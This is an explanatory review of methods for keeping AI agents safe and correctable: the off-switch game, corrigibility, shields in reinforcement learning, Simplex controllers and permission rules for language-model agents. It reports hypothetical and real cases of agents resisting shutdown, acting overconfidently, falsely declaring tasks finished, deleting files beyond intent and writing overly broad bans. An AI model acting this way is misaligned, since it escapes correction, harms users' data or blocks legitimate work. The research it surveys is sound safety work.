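*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to study this kind of asking. It begins with a remark from a 1951 broadcast in which Turing imagined keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". A machine pursuing a fixed goal might have a reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

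In their game, a robot is considering an action and wants to do what is best for a person, but it isn't sure how much the action is worth to them. It has three options:

- Act at once, without giving the person a chance to intervene.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Propose the action and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead or switches the robot off.

Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 20 or −10. Acting at once is worth 5 on average. If the robot waits and the person judges perfectly, the person allows the action only when it is worth 20, so waiting is worth 10 on average.

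Waiting can't be worse than the other options if the person's judgement is perfect and waiting itself does no harm. Call the action's true value U. Acting gives U and switching off gives 0, while waiting gives whichever of the two is larger. Waiting is therefore at least as good for every possible value of U, and so also on average. If the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better on average, however confident it is about which.

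The robot lets itself be switched off because it can learn about U from the person's decision, so it doesn't need an instinct for obedience. If it were already certain about U, it would learn nothing from the decision, and waiting would be at best as good as acting on its own choice.

### Mistakes and delays

People don't judge perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch, because the car knows much better than the toddler whether it should stop.

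Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. If the two values are equally likely, waiting is worth 10 − 15e, which is more than 5 only if e is below one third. A more confident robot has less to gain from asking and can tolerate fewer errors:

| Chance that the action is worth 20 and not −10 | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which waiting is worse |
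|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| 80% | 14 | 16 | 11% |
| 95% | 18.5 | 19 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 19.7 | 19.8 | 0.5% |

The difference between the two middle columns is also the most points the robot should be willing to lose by waiting for a perfect judge. This limit is 5 points at 50% and 0.1 points at 99%. If the delay would lose more than that, the robot does better to act.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a more forgiving kind of human error, in which people are most likely to be wrong when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

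σ² × (average responsiveness) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the robot)

Responsiveness is how much the chance of approval rises as the action becomes more valuable. The first part of the formula is large if the robot is unsure and the person's decisions closely follow the real value of the action. The second part is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. Asking a person who approves everything would be pointless, because they are not responsive at all. Someone who has to approve hundreds of requests may start approving everything.

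*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion about orders. In its model, the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person giving the orders is perfectly rational. Otherwise, a robot that works out what the person wants from their behaviour can do better by sometimes disobeying. But people have reason to allow disobedience only if the robot has understood their wishes correctly.

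### Overconfident agents

The most serious weakness of this approach is that the agent uses its own beliefs to decide whether to ask, so it is least likely to ask when it is wrongly certain. Suppose a robot is 99% sure that an action is good, but is wrong about half of the actions it feels this sure about. It will act without asking if asking would lose it more than 0.1 points. It then earns an average of 5 points per action, when it could have earned nearly 10 by asking.

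An agent that defers to people only because it is uncertain might stop deferring if an error made it too sure of itself. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) raises this objection and argues that an AI system should stay corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off, even if its code contains errors. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* gives the example of an AI that is convinced someone loves vanilla ice cream. If the person asks for chocolate, the AI may conclude that they are reluctant to admit they like something so plain.

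Making the agent doubt everything is also a poor solution. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes a hypothetical household robot that asks for permission before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion. It might never do anything its owner objected to, but it would be practically useless. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Making it more uncertain increased its incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

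Another option is to make deference take priority over the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes giving an agent five separate goals in strict order of importance, including deference to people and keeping the off switch working, with the task last. No amount of reward for finishing the task can then outweigh the other goals. This protects against an agent that is too sure about the value of its task, but designers must still decide whom the agent should defer to, so that a self-driving car, for example, does not have to obey a toddler.

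Asking before acting is different from stopping when told to, though the off-switch game combines them. The file agent can sensibly delete temporary files without asking and still stop at once when told to. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* shows that stopping can be the harder of the two when an agent has more than one job. Suppose a game lasts 100 rounds, and the robot can take an action worth −1 or another worth 1. It proposes the bad action first, and the person tells it to switch off. The robot correctly concludes that the action was bad, but it does best by staying on because it has 99 rounds left to find a better one. Giving the person a third answer, "wait", solves this, because a rational person would then choose "off" only if no other action was worth trying.

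A person can easily misjudge a plan with 50 steps, but approving each step separately means answering 50 questions. Designers can reduce the interruptions by letting the agent set its questions aside and continue with other work. For example, the file agent could set aside 40 doubtful files and send one list in the morning.

An agent has more to lose by waiting if someone else may act first. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether agents that would each defer to people on their own still do so when they interact. Two agents may both act too soon if each expects the other to act without asking, because each could lose its opportunity by waiting.

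### When the person and the agent know different things

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the agent knows, which is often untrue. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, use an example in which an agent has some code for deleting files. The person's computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The code works with only one of the two versions, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

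| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always asks "May I run the code?", the person's best policy is to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0. This is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The pair does better if the agent asks only about the newer code, which might crash the computer, and runs the older code without asking, since that loses at most 1. This is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 on average. Always asking is therefore not the best policy here, even though the person is perfectly rational and asking carries no penalty.

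The agent could solve the problem by saying, when it asks, which version the code was for. The person could then approve the code only when the two versions matched, which is worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can always defer without loss if it can pass on everything it has observed. But partial improvements, such as giving the person more information or allowing limited communication, sometimes make it best for the agent to ask less often.

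### Do language models explore too little?

These models describe what an agent should do. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested how language models choose between a familiar option and an untried one. They used three versions of Google's Gemma2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). In a text version of the bandit problem, the model chose one of several coloured buttons to press on each of 50 turns and saw the reward after each press.

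The models usually settled on the best button they had tried so far and ignored the rest. With ten buttons, the smallest model tried four on average and the two larger ones tried six or seven. They rarely tried a new button after the first ten presses. When they didn't write out their reasoning before each choice, all three tried only about a quarter of the buttons.

In another test, the researchers told the largest model to calculate scores using the optimistic exploration method UCB and press the button with the highest score. The model identified the right button 87% of the time. Even then, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time (64% according to the paper's introduction) it chose the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. More thought would not have fixed this, because the model had already worked out the answer but didn't act on it.

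Greedy choices aren't always mistakes, because exploring helps only if the agent has enough time left to use what it learns. With 20 buttons and 50 presses, the two larger models had less regret than UCB. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the test being too short for 20 buttons. By the definition of impulsiveness used here, the models may have been right to explore less in that case, though perhaps not for the right reasons.

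Schmied and colleagues trained the smallest model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for good results, which increased the share of buttons it tried by 12 percentage points. A bonus of one point for trying each new button raised the share from about 50% to 70%. When the researchers made the largest model try every button once at the start, it did almost as well as UCB, which showed that it could use information well but collected too little on its own.

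### Can an agent think too much?

Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, looked for the opposite problem, overthinking. They gave 19 models real software bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark and let them read files, edit code and run tests. Another model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, read 3,908 records of these attempts and scored each from 0 to 10 for overthinking, without being told whether the attempt had succeeded. Its scores correlated strongly with those of four human experts on a sample of 20 records.

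Cuadron and colleagues defined overthinking as relying on internal reasoning when the agent should have been getting information from its surroundings, rather than as spending a long time on a problem. They looked for three patterns. Some agents kept planning and did little. Others issued a series of commands that depended on one another without waiting for any results. A third group gave up or declared the job finished because of what they predicted would happen, without checking. Agents with higher overthinking scores tended to fix fewer bugs. Models trained to reason at length had an average overthinking score of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for other models.

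The second and third patterns look more like impulsiveness than excessive care. An agent can think for a long time and still act too soon if it spent that time reasoning when it would have learned more from a quick test.

The results for OpenAI's o1 model also contradict the idea that less thinking is better. With high reasoning effort, o1 fixed 29.1% of the bugs for $1,400. With low effort, it fixed 21.0% for $400, and its average overthinking score was higher (2.8 versus 2.4). The researchers matched the high-effort result for less money by running the low-effort version three times on each bug and keeping the attempt with the lowest overthinking score, which fixed 30.3% of the bugs for $1,200.

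Better access to tools made a larger difference. When o1 could request tools through a built-in format, it fixed 47.7% of bugs at high effort, up from 29.1%, and its overthinking score fell from 2.4 to 1.1. The same change raised its score on a different benchmark only from 36% to 41%, so Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the format alone explains the improvement.

The link between overthinking and failure doesn't prove that overthinking causes failure. An agent stuck on a hard bug may start making elaborate plans because nothing else has worked. Smaller models also overthought more, and Cuadron and colleagues suggest that this is because such models have trouble understanding their surroundings.

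Much stronger models have since replaced the ones used in both studies, so the studies' percentages don't describe current agents. But the distinction between thinking and looking matters however capable the model is. The coding agent that reportedly erased a developer's live files could have reasoned for an hour without learning whether the folders were safe to delete, while a command showing where the Windows junctions led would have taken less than a second.

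## How can an action be checked when the agent has a model of its world?

Running a command to see where a folder leads establishes one fact. An agent can learn much more before it acts if it has a model of its world, a description of the world's possible states and of the states that can follow each action. A program can then trace the possible results of a proposed action, including harm that would occur only after several steps.

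### Stopping the action or stopping the idea

The idea of building a mind around prohibitions predates most programs of this kind. Minsky (1980), in *Jokes and the Logic of the Cognitive Unconscious*, argued that common-sense reasoning goes wrong in too many ways for anyone to repair it, so each person builds up a private collection of "censors" that block the kinds of mistake they have made before.

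Some of these censors stop a bad idea that is already in the mind. Others recognise the states that tend to come before it and redirect thought so that the idea never forms. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky reserved the word "censor" for the second kind and called the first a "suppressor". According to the section *Censors*, a suppressor wastes time because it steps in just before an action, and nothing can happen until the mind finds an alternative. A censor causes no delay because it steps in while other options are still open.

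Censors are harder to build, though, because a suppressor only has to recognise the bad state, while a censor has to recognise whatever leads up to it, and one bad event can have many precursors. In the file agent, a suppressor would catch the command to delete contract_OLD just before it ran. A censor might keep the agent from considering deletion once it had opened the legal department's folder. This is quicker, but it would also keep the agent from deleting the department's temporary files.

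Like Turing, Minsky thought that avoiding mistakes has a drawback. In the book's section *Humor and Censorship*, he writes that people who stick to cautious, logical reasoning make fewer errors but also discover fewer new ideas.

In *Negative Expertise*, Minsky (1994) complained that the expert systems of the time consisted almost entirely of rules about what to do. Human experts also know what not to do, such as walking towards a nearby precipice. This knowledge is hard to study because it never shows in their behaviour. For example, someone leaving a room doesn't consider the window and reject it.

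Minsky suggested dividing a machine's mind into an A-brain, which deals with the world, and a B-brain, which observes and influences only the A-brain. The B-brain could interrupt an A-brain that kept repeating itself, even without understanding the A-brain's task. But because a checker like that has no model of the outside world, it could detect that a robot's planning was stuck in a loop but not that the robot was heading for a cliff.

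### A planner that can refuse

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) gave a planning program a way to reason about harm. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. In one of their examples, a software robot has to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up to tape.

Their solution was to let people state conditions that the agent must not disturb. One condition might be that every file either still exists or has a copy on tape. The agent may then delete a file only if it has a copy on tape. It doesn't have to repair anything that was already wrong when it started, such as a file that somebody else had deleted. One advantage is that these conditions can never contradict one another, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

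The planner builds its plan one action at a time. Before adding an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. If an effect might break a constraint, the planner has four options:

- **Disavow** the threat, if the effect is already true. Deleting a file that is already gone changes nothing.
- **Confront** it, if the harm happens only in certain circumstances, by making sure they don't arise. Restoring a poster from the Trash overwrites an older one only if both have the same name, so the planner can rename the older poster first.
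- **Evade** it, by adding a step that keeps the condition true. The planner can copy a file to tape before deleting it.
- **Refuse** the action and look for another way to reach the goal. If there isn't one, the agent turns down the request.

Weld and Etzioni also defined a weaker kind of constraint for tidiness, which gives way to the user's request where a safety constraint would override it. For example, an agent that unpacks compressed files to search them should compress them again afterwards, unless the user's request requires leaving them unpacked.

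Each comparison is quick, because its running time grows only in proportion to the number of effects and the size of the constraints. But the planner may need much longer to find a plan, because fewer plans are acceptable.

The method has two serious weaknesses. It protects only what the constraint literally describes, so an agent could erase the contents of every document and still satisfy the condition above, because an empty file still counts as a file. It also assumes that the agent knows everything relevant about the initial state, that nobody else changes anything and that every action has a predictable result. In a real company, someone might edit a document after the agent copied it to tape. Weld and Etzioni thought the most important question they had left open was how to relax these assumptions.

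### Shielding

A robot on a slippery floor can't predict exactly where a step will take it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) deals with this by treating safety as a game against the environment. The agent chooses an action, and the environment is assumed to respond with the worst result that the model allows. A shield checks each action and permits only those after which the agent can still win the game, which means avoiding harm forever.

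A computer can find those actions before the agent starts work:

1. Begin with the set of all states that are not themselves harmful.
2. Remove every state in which no action is sure to keep the agent inside the set.
3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing left to remove.
4. In each remaining state, allow only the actions whose every possible result lies inside the set.

If W₀ is the starting set, each pass computes

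Wₖ₊₁ = all states s in Wₖ that have some action a for which every possible next state is in Wₖ

With a finite number of states, this has to end, because every pass except the last removes at least one.

For example, a robot might be in a corridor of five cells, where it can step left, step right or stay still. Cell 5 is a drop, and the floor of cell 4 slopes so steeply that the robot may slide into cell 5 whichever action it takes.

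The set begins with cells 1 to 4. The first pass removes cell 4, because no action there is sure to keep the robot out of the drop. The second pass keeps cell 3, because the robot can stay there or step left. Nothing else changes, which leaves cells 1, 2 and 3 as the final set. So the shield blocks the step from cell 3 to cell 4 and lets the robot do anything else in those three cells.

A simpler checker that tested only whether the next cell was a drop would allow the step into cell 4, where the robot would have no safe action left. If cell 3 sloped too, so that the robot might slide from it into cell 4, the second pass would remove cell 3 as well, and the shield would have to stop the robot at cell 2.

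Alshiekh and colleagues give a more practical example, a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second, and 0 to 1 litre flows out. After opening or closing, the valve must stay that way for at least three seconds. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because from 94 litres, three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and fill the tank. The agent can concentrate on learning when heating uses the least energy, which the model doesn't describe.

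They proved that a shield built this way prevents every violation if the model is correct. They also proved that it interferes as little as possible, because it blocks an action only if, according to the model, the agent might afterwards be unable to avoid harm. The shield is much stricter than a cap on average cost, since it rules out a slide into the drop even if the chance of sliding is one in a million.

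### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

Engineers can place a shield before or after the agent's choice. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe. Minsky's censors and suppressors differ in a similar way, although a post-posed shield needn't cause any delay if it has computed a substitute beforehand.

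With a preemptive shield, the agent in effect learns in a smaller world that contains no unsafe actions. Learning methods that reliably find the best policy in ordinary decision processes therefore find the best safe policy here. The learning program must accept a list of permitted actions that changes at every step. As Pranger and Könighofer (2026) explain in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, a post-posed shield works with any learning program, but correcting the agent's actions can bias what it learns. A post-posed shield also works with an agent that no longer learns.

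The bias arises because the agent chose one action and received the reward for another. Say the robot in cell 3 proposes a step right, the shield substitutes a step left, and the robot loses a point for moving away from its goal. If the training program records that lost point against "right", the estimate for "right" will describe the result of going left. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the agent on the action it carried out.

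Alshiekh and colleagues considered two ways to train the agent when the shield replaces an unsafe proposal. One credits the unsafe proposal with the reward that the safe replacement earned. The agent may then go on proposing unsafe actions forever, since the shield always replaces them. The other penalizes the unsafe proposal, which discourages such proposals but doesn't guarantee that they will stop. The shield therefore has to stay in place after training in either case. A preemptive shield has to stay too, because an agent that has never tried to step into cell 4 has had no chance to learn why it shouldn't.

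They also let the agent rank several actions, so that the shield could carry out the first safe one. The agent could then update its estimates for several actions after a single step, including the unsafe ones it had ranked higher.

### Tests of shielding

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in two grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari game *Seaquest*. Building a shield took two seconds or less in every case where they reported a time. In the grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting a wall, and in one of them it also had to avoid a moving opponent. Only robots without a shield ever finished a round with a negative reward. In the larger grid, only one version of the shielded robot found the best route, the one that ranked three actions and was not penalised for proposing unsafe ones.

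The simulated car learned to drive around a block. Without a shield, it was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In *Seaquest*, where a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented all violations of the safety rules and left the score about the same.

These results show that safety and reward need not conflict. Preventing crashes also saves the learner the time it would have lost to them, much as a safety rule let the Mars rover keep exploring by keeping it out of craters. But the tasks were small, and the researchers had accurate models of them.

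Pranger and Könighofer found a similar pattern in 2026 with an agent on a slippery path beside lava. The agent received 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 1 for falling in. Their shield tolerated a small risk, 1% in one version and 0.1% in another. With either version, the agent earned high rewards early in training and seldom fell in. The unshielded agent also ended up with a reasonable reward, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training, so its reward alone would not have shown how often it failed.

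### Accepting some risk

A shield that forbids every risk may leave an agent with few actions it can take. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) studied shields that limit the chance of harm to a level chosen by the user. They proved that no such shield can both guarantee the limit and never interfere with a sufficiently safe agent.

A shield can check only the run in progress, while the limit applies across all possible runs. For example, suppose a coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms, each with a safe exit and an exit over a fatal drop, and the operators will accept a 50% chance of a fall. A robot that takes the drop in only one of the rooms meets this limit, whichever room it is. But if the shield allows the drop in both rooms, a robot that always takes it is certain to fall. The shield must therefore block the drop in at least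 one room, and it will then interfere with a robot that takes the drop only in that room, even though that robot already met the limit.

Designers often use a cruder rule, which blocks an action only if it is much riskier than the safest alternative. This rule does not guarantee a limit on overall risk, because individually acceptable risks can add up. In a power-management task with a risk limit of 1%, a shield of this type blocked nothing and left the agent with a 47.9% chance of failure.

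Heck and colleagues designed a shield that does respect the limit. It begins by allowing only the safest actions. After each run, it adds risky choices that the agent proposed, as long as the total risk of everything it allows stays within the limit. The agent may therefore find that the shield blocks a choice on one run and permits it on the next. The researchers tested this on a slippery corridor with a pit, using an agent trained to maximise reward without regard to safety:

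| Shield | Chance of falling into the pit | Share of the agent's choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 100% |
| Forbids all avoidable risk | 0% | 2% |
| Limits risk to 5% | 0% | 2% |
| Limits risk to 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Limits risk to 20% | 12.5% | 94% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. This agent met the 20% limit without any help, yet the shield still blocked 6% of its choices.

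The new shield also needs more computation and memory. On one drone-delivery task, it answered 700 queries a second and used about 430 megabytes of extra memory, while the strict shield answered 2,700 a second and used less than 2 megabytes extra. A rate of 700 queries a second is fast enough for many robots, but the test used small models on a powerful computer.

### Machines that can't stop at once

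Shields of this kind work with separate states and steps, whereas cars and aircraft move continuously. Control engineers had developed their own approach, the Simplex architecture, by the 1990s. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that its original purpose was to let engineers test complicated new controllers on machines where a failure would be dangerous. It has three parts:

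- a high-performance controller, which may be a neural network and which nobody has proved safe
- a simple controller that engineers trust to keep the machine safe, though it may perform less well
- a decision module that monitors the machine and switches to the simple controller when necessary.

The decision module has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes states that are acceptable now from those that are recoverable, meaning that the simple controller can keep the machine safe from then on. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 10 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. If it is 5 metres from a wall at that speed, its state is acceptable because it hasn't hit anything, but it is no longer recoverable.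 If the module checks the car ten times a second, it must switch when the car is a little more than 11 metres from the wall, because the car covers another metre before the next check and may be speeding up.

Engineers use this approach in aircraft. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a ground-collision avoidance system whose backup controller rolls the aircraft and pulls it up in a fixed manoeuvre. The survey also describes designs that don't need a backup controller that has been proved safe. They compute escape paths while the machine is running and store the latest safe one. If the computer can't find a safe path from where the next action would lead, the machine follows the stored path instead.

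In the traditional design, the simple controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, added a way to return control to the neural network when it is safe. Their system also retrains the network after it proposes an unsafe action, so that the simple controller should intervene less often. They tested it on a rover crossing a field of obstacles and on a controller for an artificial pancreas.

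A safety filter changes the proposed command only as much as it has to, where Simplex replaces the whole controller. Many filters rely on a barrier function, h, which gives every state a safety margin. The margin is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The discrete barrier condition is

h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(xₖ)

where xₖ is the machine's state at step k, xₖ₊₁ is the state that the model predicts after the command, and γ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. The condition means that one step may use up at most a fraction γ of the remaining margin. If the margin starts at zero or more, it can never become negative. At each step, the filter picks the command closest to the proposed one that meets the condition.

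Suppose a slow robot is 2 metres from a drop, h is its distance from the drop in metres, and γ is 0.25. The robot proposes to move 0.8 metres forward. It must still be at least 1.5 metres from the drop after this move, so the filter shortens the move to 0.5 metres. The next move can be at most 0.375 metres. The robot can keep approaching the edge in smaller and smaller steps, but it can't go over. With a smaller γ, the filter would start slowing the robot further from the edge.

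Distance is a good enough margin for this robot because it can stop immediately. It would be useless for the car, which still has a margin of 5 metres when a crash is unavoidable. The engineers would need to subtract the stopping distance, which gives −5 metres. Choosing h therefore requires them to work out which states are recoverable, as Simplex does, and this is much harder for an aircraft in turbulence than for a car on a straight road.

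*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that safety filters can also chatter, switching commands rapidly back and forth. According to the paper, Simplex is a better choice for machines with little computing power, but its success depends on how well engineers can describe the recoverable states.

### Rechecking an agent after it learns

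Shields and filters test individual actions. Engineers can instead test an agent's whole plan before it starts work, but if the agent keeps learning, its plan may change after they approve it. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, which first appeared in 2000, Gordon (2011) set out to recheck plans quickly enough for agents that adapt while they work. Gordon gives "Never delete a user's file" as one example of a rule such an agent might have to obey.

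Gordon represented each plan as a finite-state automaton, which is a list of states with the conditions for moving between them. A program called a model checker searches all the states the plan can reach to test whether it could ever break a rule. If it could, the checker produces an example of how, which the agent can use to repair the plan or choose a different change to it.

Some changes to a plan don't need rechecking. If a plan never deletes a user's file, removing one of its options can't make it do so, because every sequence of actions that remains was possible before. Removing an option could, however, break a rule that the agent must eventually finish a task. Gordon proved that several useful kinds of change need no rechecking for certain classes of rules. For other changes, Gordon designed methods that recheck only what the change might have affected. In tests, one of these methods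 was up to half a billion times faster than checking everything again.

Speed matters especially when several agents work together, because the checker has to consider every combination of their states. Three agents with ten states each have 1,000 combinations, and ten such agents have 10 billion. A change that looks sensible for one agent can harm the group. Gordon describes how AT&T tried to help with a power shortage in New York in 1991 by connecting its own generators to the local grid. The resulting overload cut off AT&T's own power, its telephone network failed, and the failure spread until it stopped air travel across the country.

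Under a rule that approves only changes proven safe, Turing's self-modifying pupil would miss some harmless improvements. This rule works best for plans that a checker can search completely, which excludes most large neural networks. A shield avoids this problem because its guarantee doesn't depend on how the agent makes its choices. The agent can learn anything, and the shield needs rebuilding only if the safety rule or the model of the world changes.

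### Where the guarantee fails

The proof behind a shield covers only what is in the model. If the corridor's designers didn't know that cell 3 was slippery too, their shield would let the robot wait there until it slid into cell 4. Alshiekh and colleagues' method can fail badly when this happens, because it counts any event that the model rules out as a win for the agent and allows every action from then on. Anyone using such a shield should add an alarm that stops the robot when the world departs from the model.

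Sometimes engineers know which results are possible but not how likely they are. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that estimates these probabilities from the agent's experience. At first the estimates were so uncertain that almost every action seemed dangerous. An agent that took only the actions the shield allowed might never have gathered enough experience to show that some of the others were safe. The researchers therefore let the agent choose a random action on 5% of steps, even if the shield would have blocked it. In two of their five test worlds, agents that explored only within the shield's limits missed better routes. The method reduces harm during learning but can't rule it out, because the shield has to learn from some actions that it would have blocked.

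Caution about unfamiliar actions can make an agent less safe. In a test of aircraft collision avoidance, a shield that assumed the worst about unexplored actions kept the agent on a route it already knew, although a safer one may have existed.

A shield also needs information about which state the agent is in. Suppose the robot's position sensor can be wrong by one cell. When the sensor shows cell 2, the robot may be in cell 3, where a step right is unsafe, so the shield must block that step even though it is usually harmless. In the *Seaquest* experiment, the agent received only the screen image, but the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the game's simulator. A real submarine would need instruments to measure both, and the shield would be only as reliable as those instruments.

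Another difficulty is the number of states. If the file agent can keep or delete each of 200,000 files, there are 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible outcomes, a number with more than 60,000 digits. Pranger and Könighofer's software lists every state individually, so it can handle only small problems. Designers can often simplify the model by leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety. The shield for the simulated car, for instance, needed only the side on which a wall was closer than 60 pixels. A shield for the file agent could check one file at a time and record only whether it exists and whether it has a backup, which makes four states. But this would miss the harm done by deleting a small file that a hundred spreadsheets depend on.

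Designers can also save computing time by limiting how many steps ahead the shield calculates, but the danger may lie just beyond the limit. Brorholt and colleagues tested this with a choice between two 100-step roads, one safe and the other risky but more rewarding. With a shield that calculated 75 steps ahead, the agent took the risky road. It earned an average reward of 9.57, and 40.1% of its journeys ended in harm. With a limit of 100 steps, it took the safe road, earned 5.12 and came to no harm. But looking further ahead can also reduce the reward greatly. In another test, raising the limit from 6 steps to 200 cut the share of unsafe runs from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the average reward fell from 24.61 to 1.24. This was partly because the shield allowed a 5% risk over the whole period it considered, so a longer period left less room for risk at each step.

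Finally, there may be no safe action to fall back on. If the robot starts in cell 4, no action the shield can offer is sure to work. Pranger and Könighofer's shield then allows only the least dangerous actions, which is sensible but no longer guarantees safety. An aircraft that loses both engines can't stop and wait for advice, and a car's backup controller is no help if the brakes have failed. The file agent, by contrast, can almost always leave a file where it is, but nobody has a complete model of who will need which file.

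## How are the actions of language-model agents checked?

To compute a shield, engineers need a list of the world's possible states and the possible results of each action. Nobody can write such a list for an agent that works by typing commands. A single command can delete a folder, email a customer, or download a program and run it. The agent can also write programs, and no checker can determine for every program whether it will ever delete a file, for the same reason that no program can solve the halting problem.

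A complete list of states still wouldn't show which ones are harmful, because that often depends on what the user meant. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) imagine a user who asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The transfer is a mistake if the money goes to a new employee named Bob instead of the user's son. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user told the agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared group of computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to somebody else.

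Each check catches only some mistakes, so developers combine several. Suppose a lawyer asks the file agent to "clear out the old drafts", and the agent proposes to delete contract_OLD. Despite its name, the file is the version the client signed, and a colleague opened it that afternoon.

### Written permission rules

The simplest check is a written rule that a program applies to every proposed action. AgentSpec is a language for writing such rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions under which it applies, and what should happen then. A rule that covers contract_OLD might look like this:

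```
rule @ask_before_deleting
trigger delete_file
check opened_in_last_30_days
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The engineers would also have to write a short program that looks up when someone last opened the file. The last instruction pauses the agent until the user approves or refuses. A rule can instead end the task, substitute another action such as archiving, or prompt the language model to choose again, naming the rule it was about to break.

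Rules like this take little time to check. For a coding agent whose tasks took 25.4 seconds on average, testing the conditions took 2.83 milliseconds. At that speed, checking all 200,000 files would add less than ten minutes to the night's work.

Wang and colleagues tested their rules on RedCode-Exec, a set of 750 instructions that ask a coding agent to do something risky, with 30 in each of 25 categories. The agent tried to run a program in response to 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs. The rules flagged nothing in two categories, because the agent had written sound code instead of the flawed code described in the instructions. In the other categories, they flagged 91% of the 364 programs. The researchers then read the flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm.

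The result is less useful for the file agent than it looks. The coding agent ran no code for any of the 30 instructions to delete sensitive files, so the experiment never tested the rule against deletion. The researchers also wrote their rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, whereas the file agent's engineers won't have a list of the mistakes it will make.

The RedCode test contains no harmless instructions, so it doesn't measure how much ordinary work the rules would block. Another of the paper's tests, in which an agent controls a household robot, includes both harmless and dangerous tasks. Without rules, the agent carried out 79% of the dangerous tasks that involved breaking or dropping things. With rules, it carried out none of the dangerous tasks in any of ten categories, and its success rate on harmless tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%.

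Writing rules takes work, so Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write them from a tenth of the test cases. Its rules caught 87% of the risky programs. Some of the misses happened because the rules protected only the files named in the examples and not similar files in the same folders. The rules for the robot also went wrong in the other direction. Given the vague requirement not to pour liquids unsafely, the model banned pouring altogether, so the robot couldn't water a houseplant. On the paper's figures, about 96% of the actions that these rules flagged were dangerous, but the rules missed 29% of the dangerous ones. (Elsewhere the paper describes the 96% as the share of risky cases caught, which would contradict the second figure.)

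A written rule also works only if it detects the action. A rule might detect deletions by looking for the command "rm" in the agent's program, but there are many other ways to delete a file. An agent might use one simply because it is more convenient, and the rule would not trigger. A rule based on when files were last opened would not protect a signed contract that nobody had opened since the spring.

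### A second model as the judge

A language model can apply a rule like "don't delete documents that people are using" without a programmer having to define "using". *ShieldAgent* (2025) describes a checker that keeps written rules but has a model find out whether their conditions hold. For contract_OLD it would work roughly like this:

1. Collect the rules about deletion, which *ShieldAgent* stores together as a "rule circuit", and list the facts they depend on.
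2. Search a memory of earlier successful checks for similar cases to use as examples.
3. Write a step-by-step plan for settling each fact, and carry it out with tools.
4. Mark each fact as true or false, and use the results to test the deletion against the rules.

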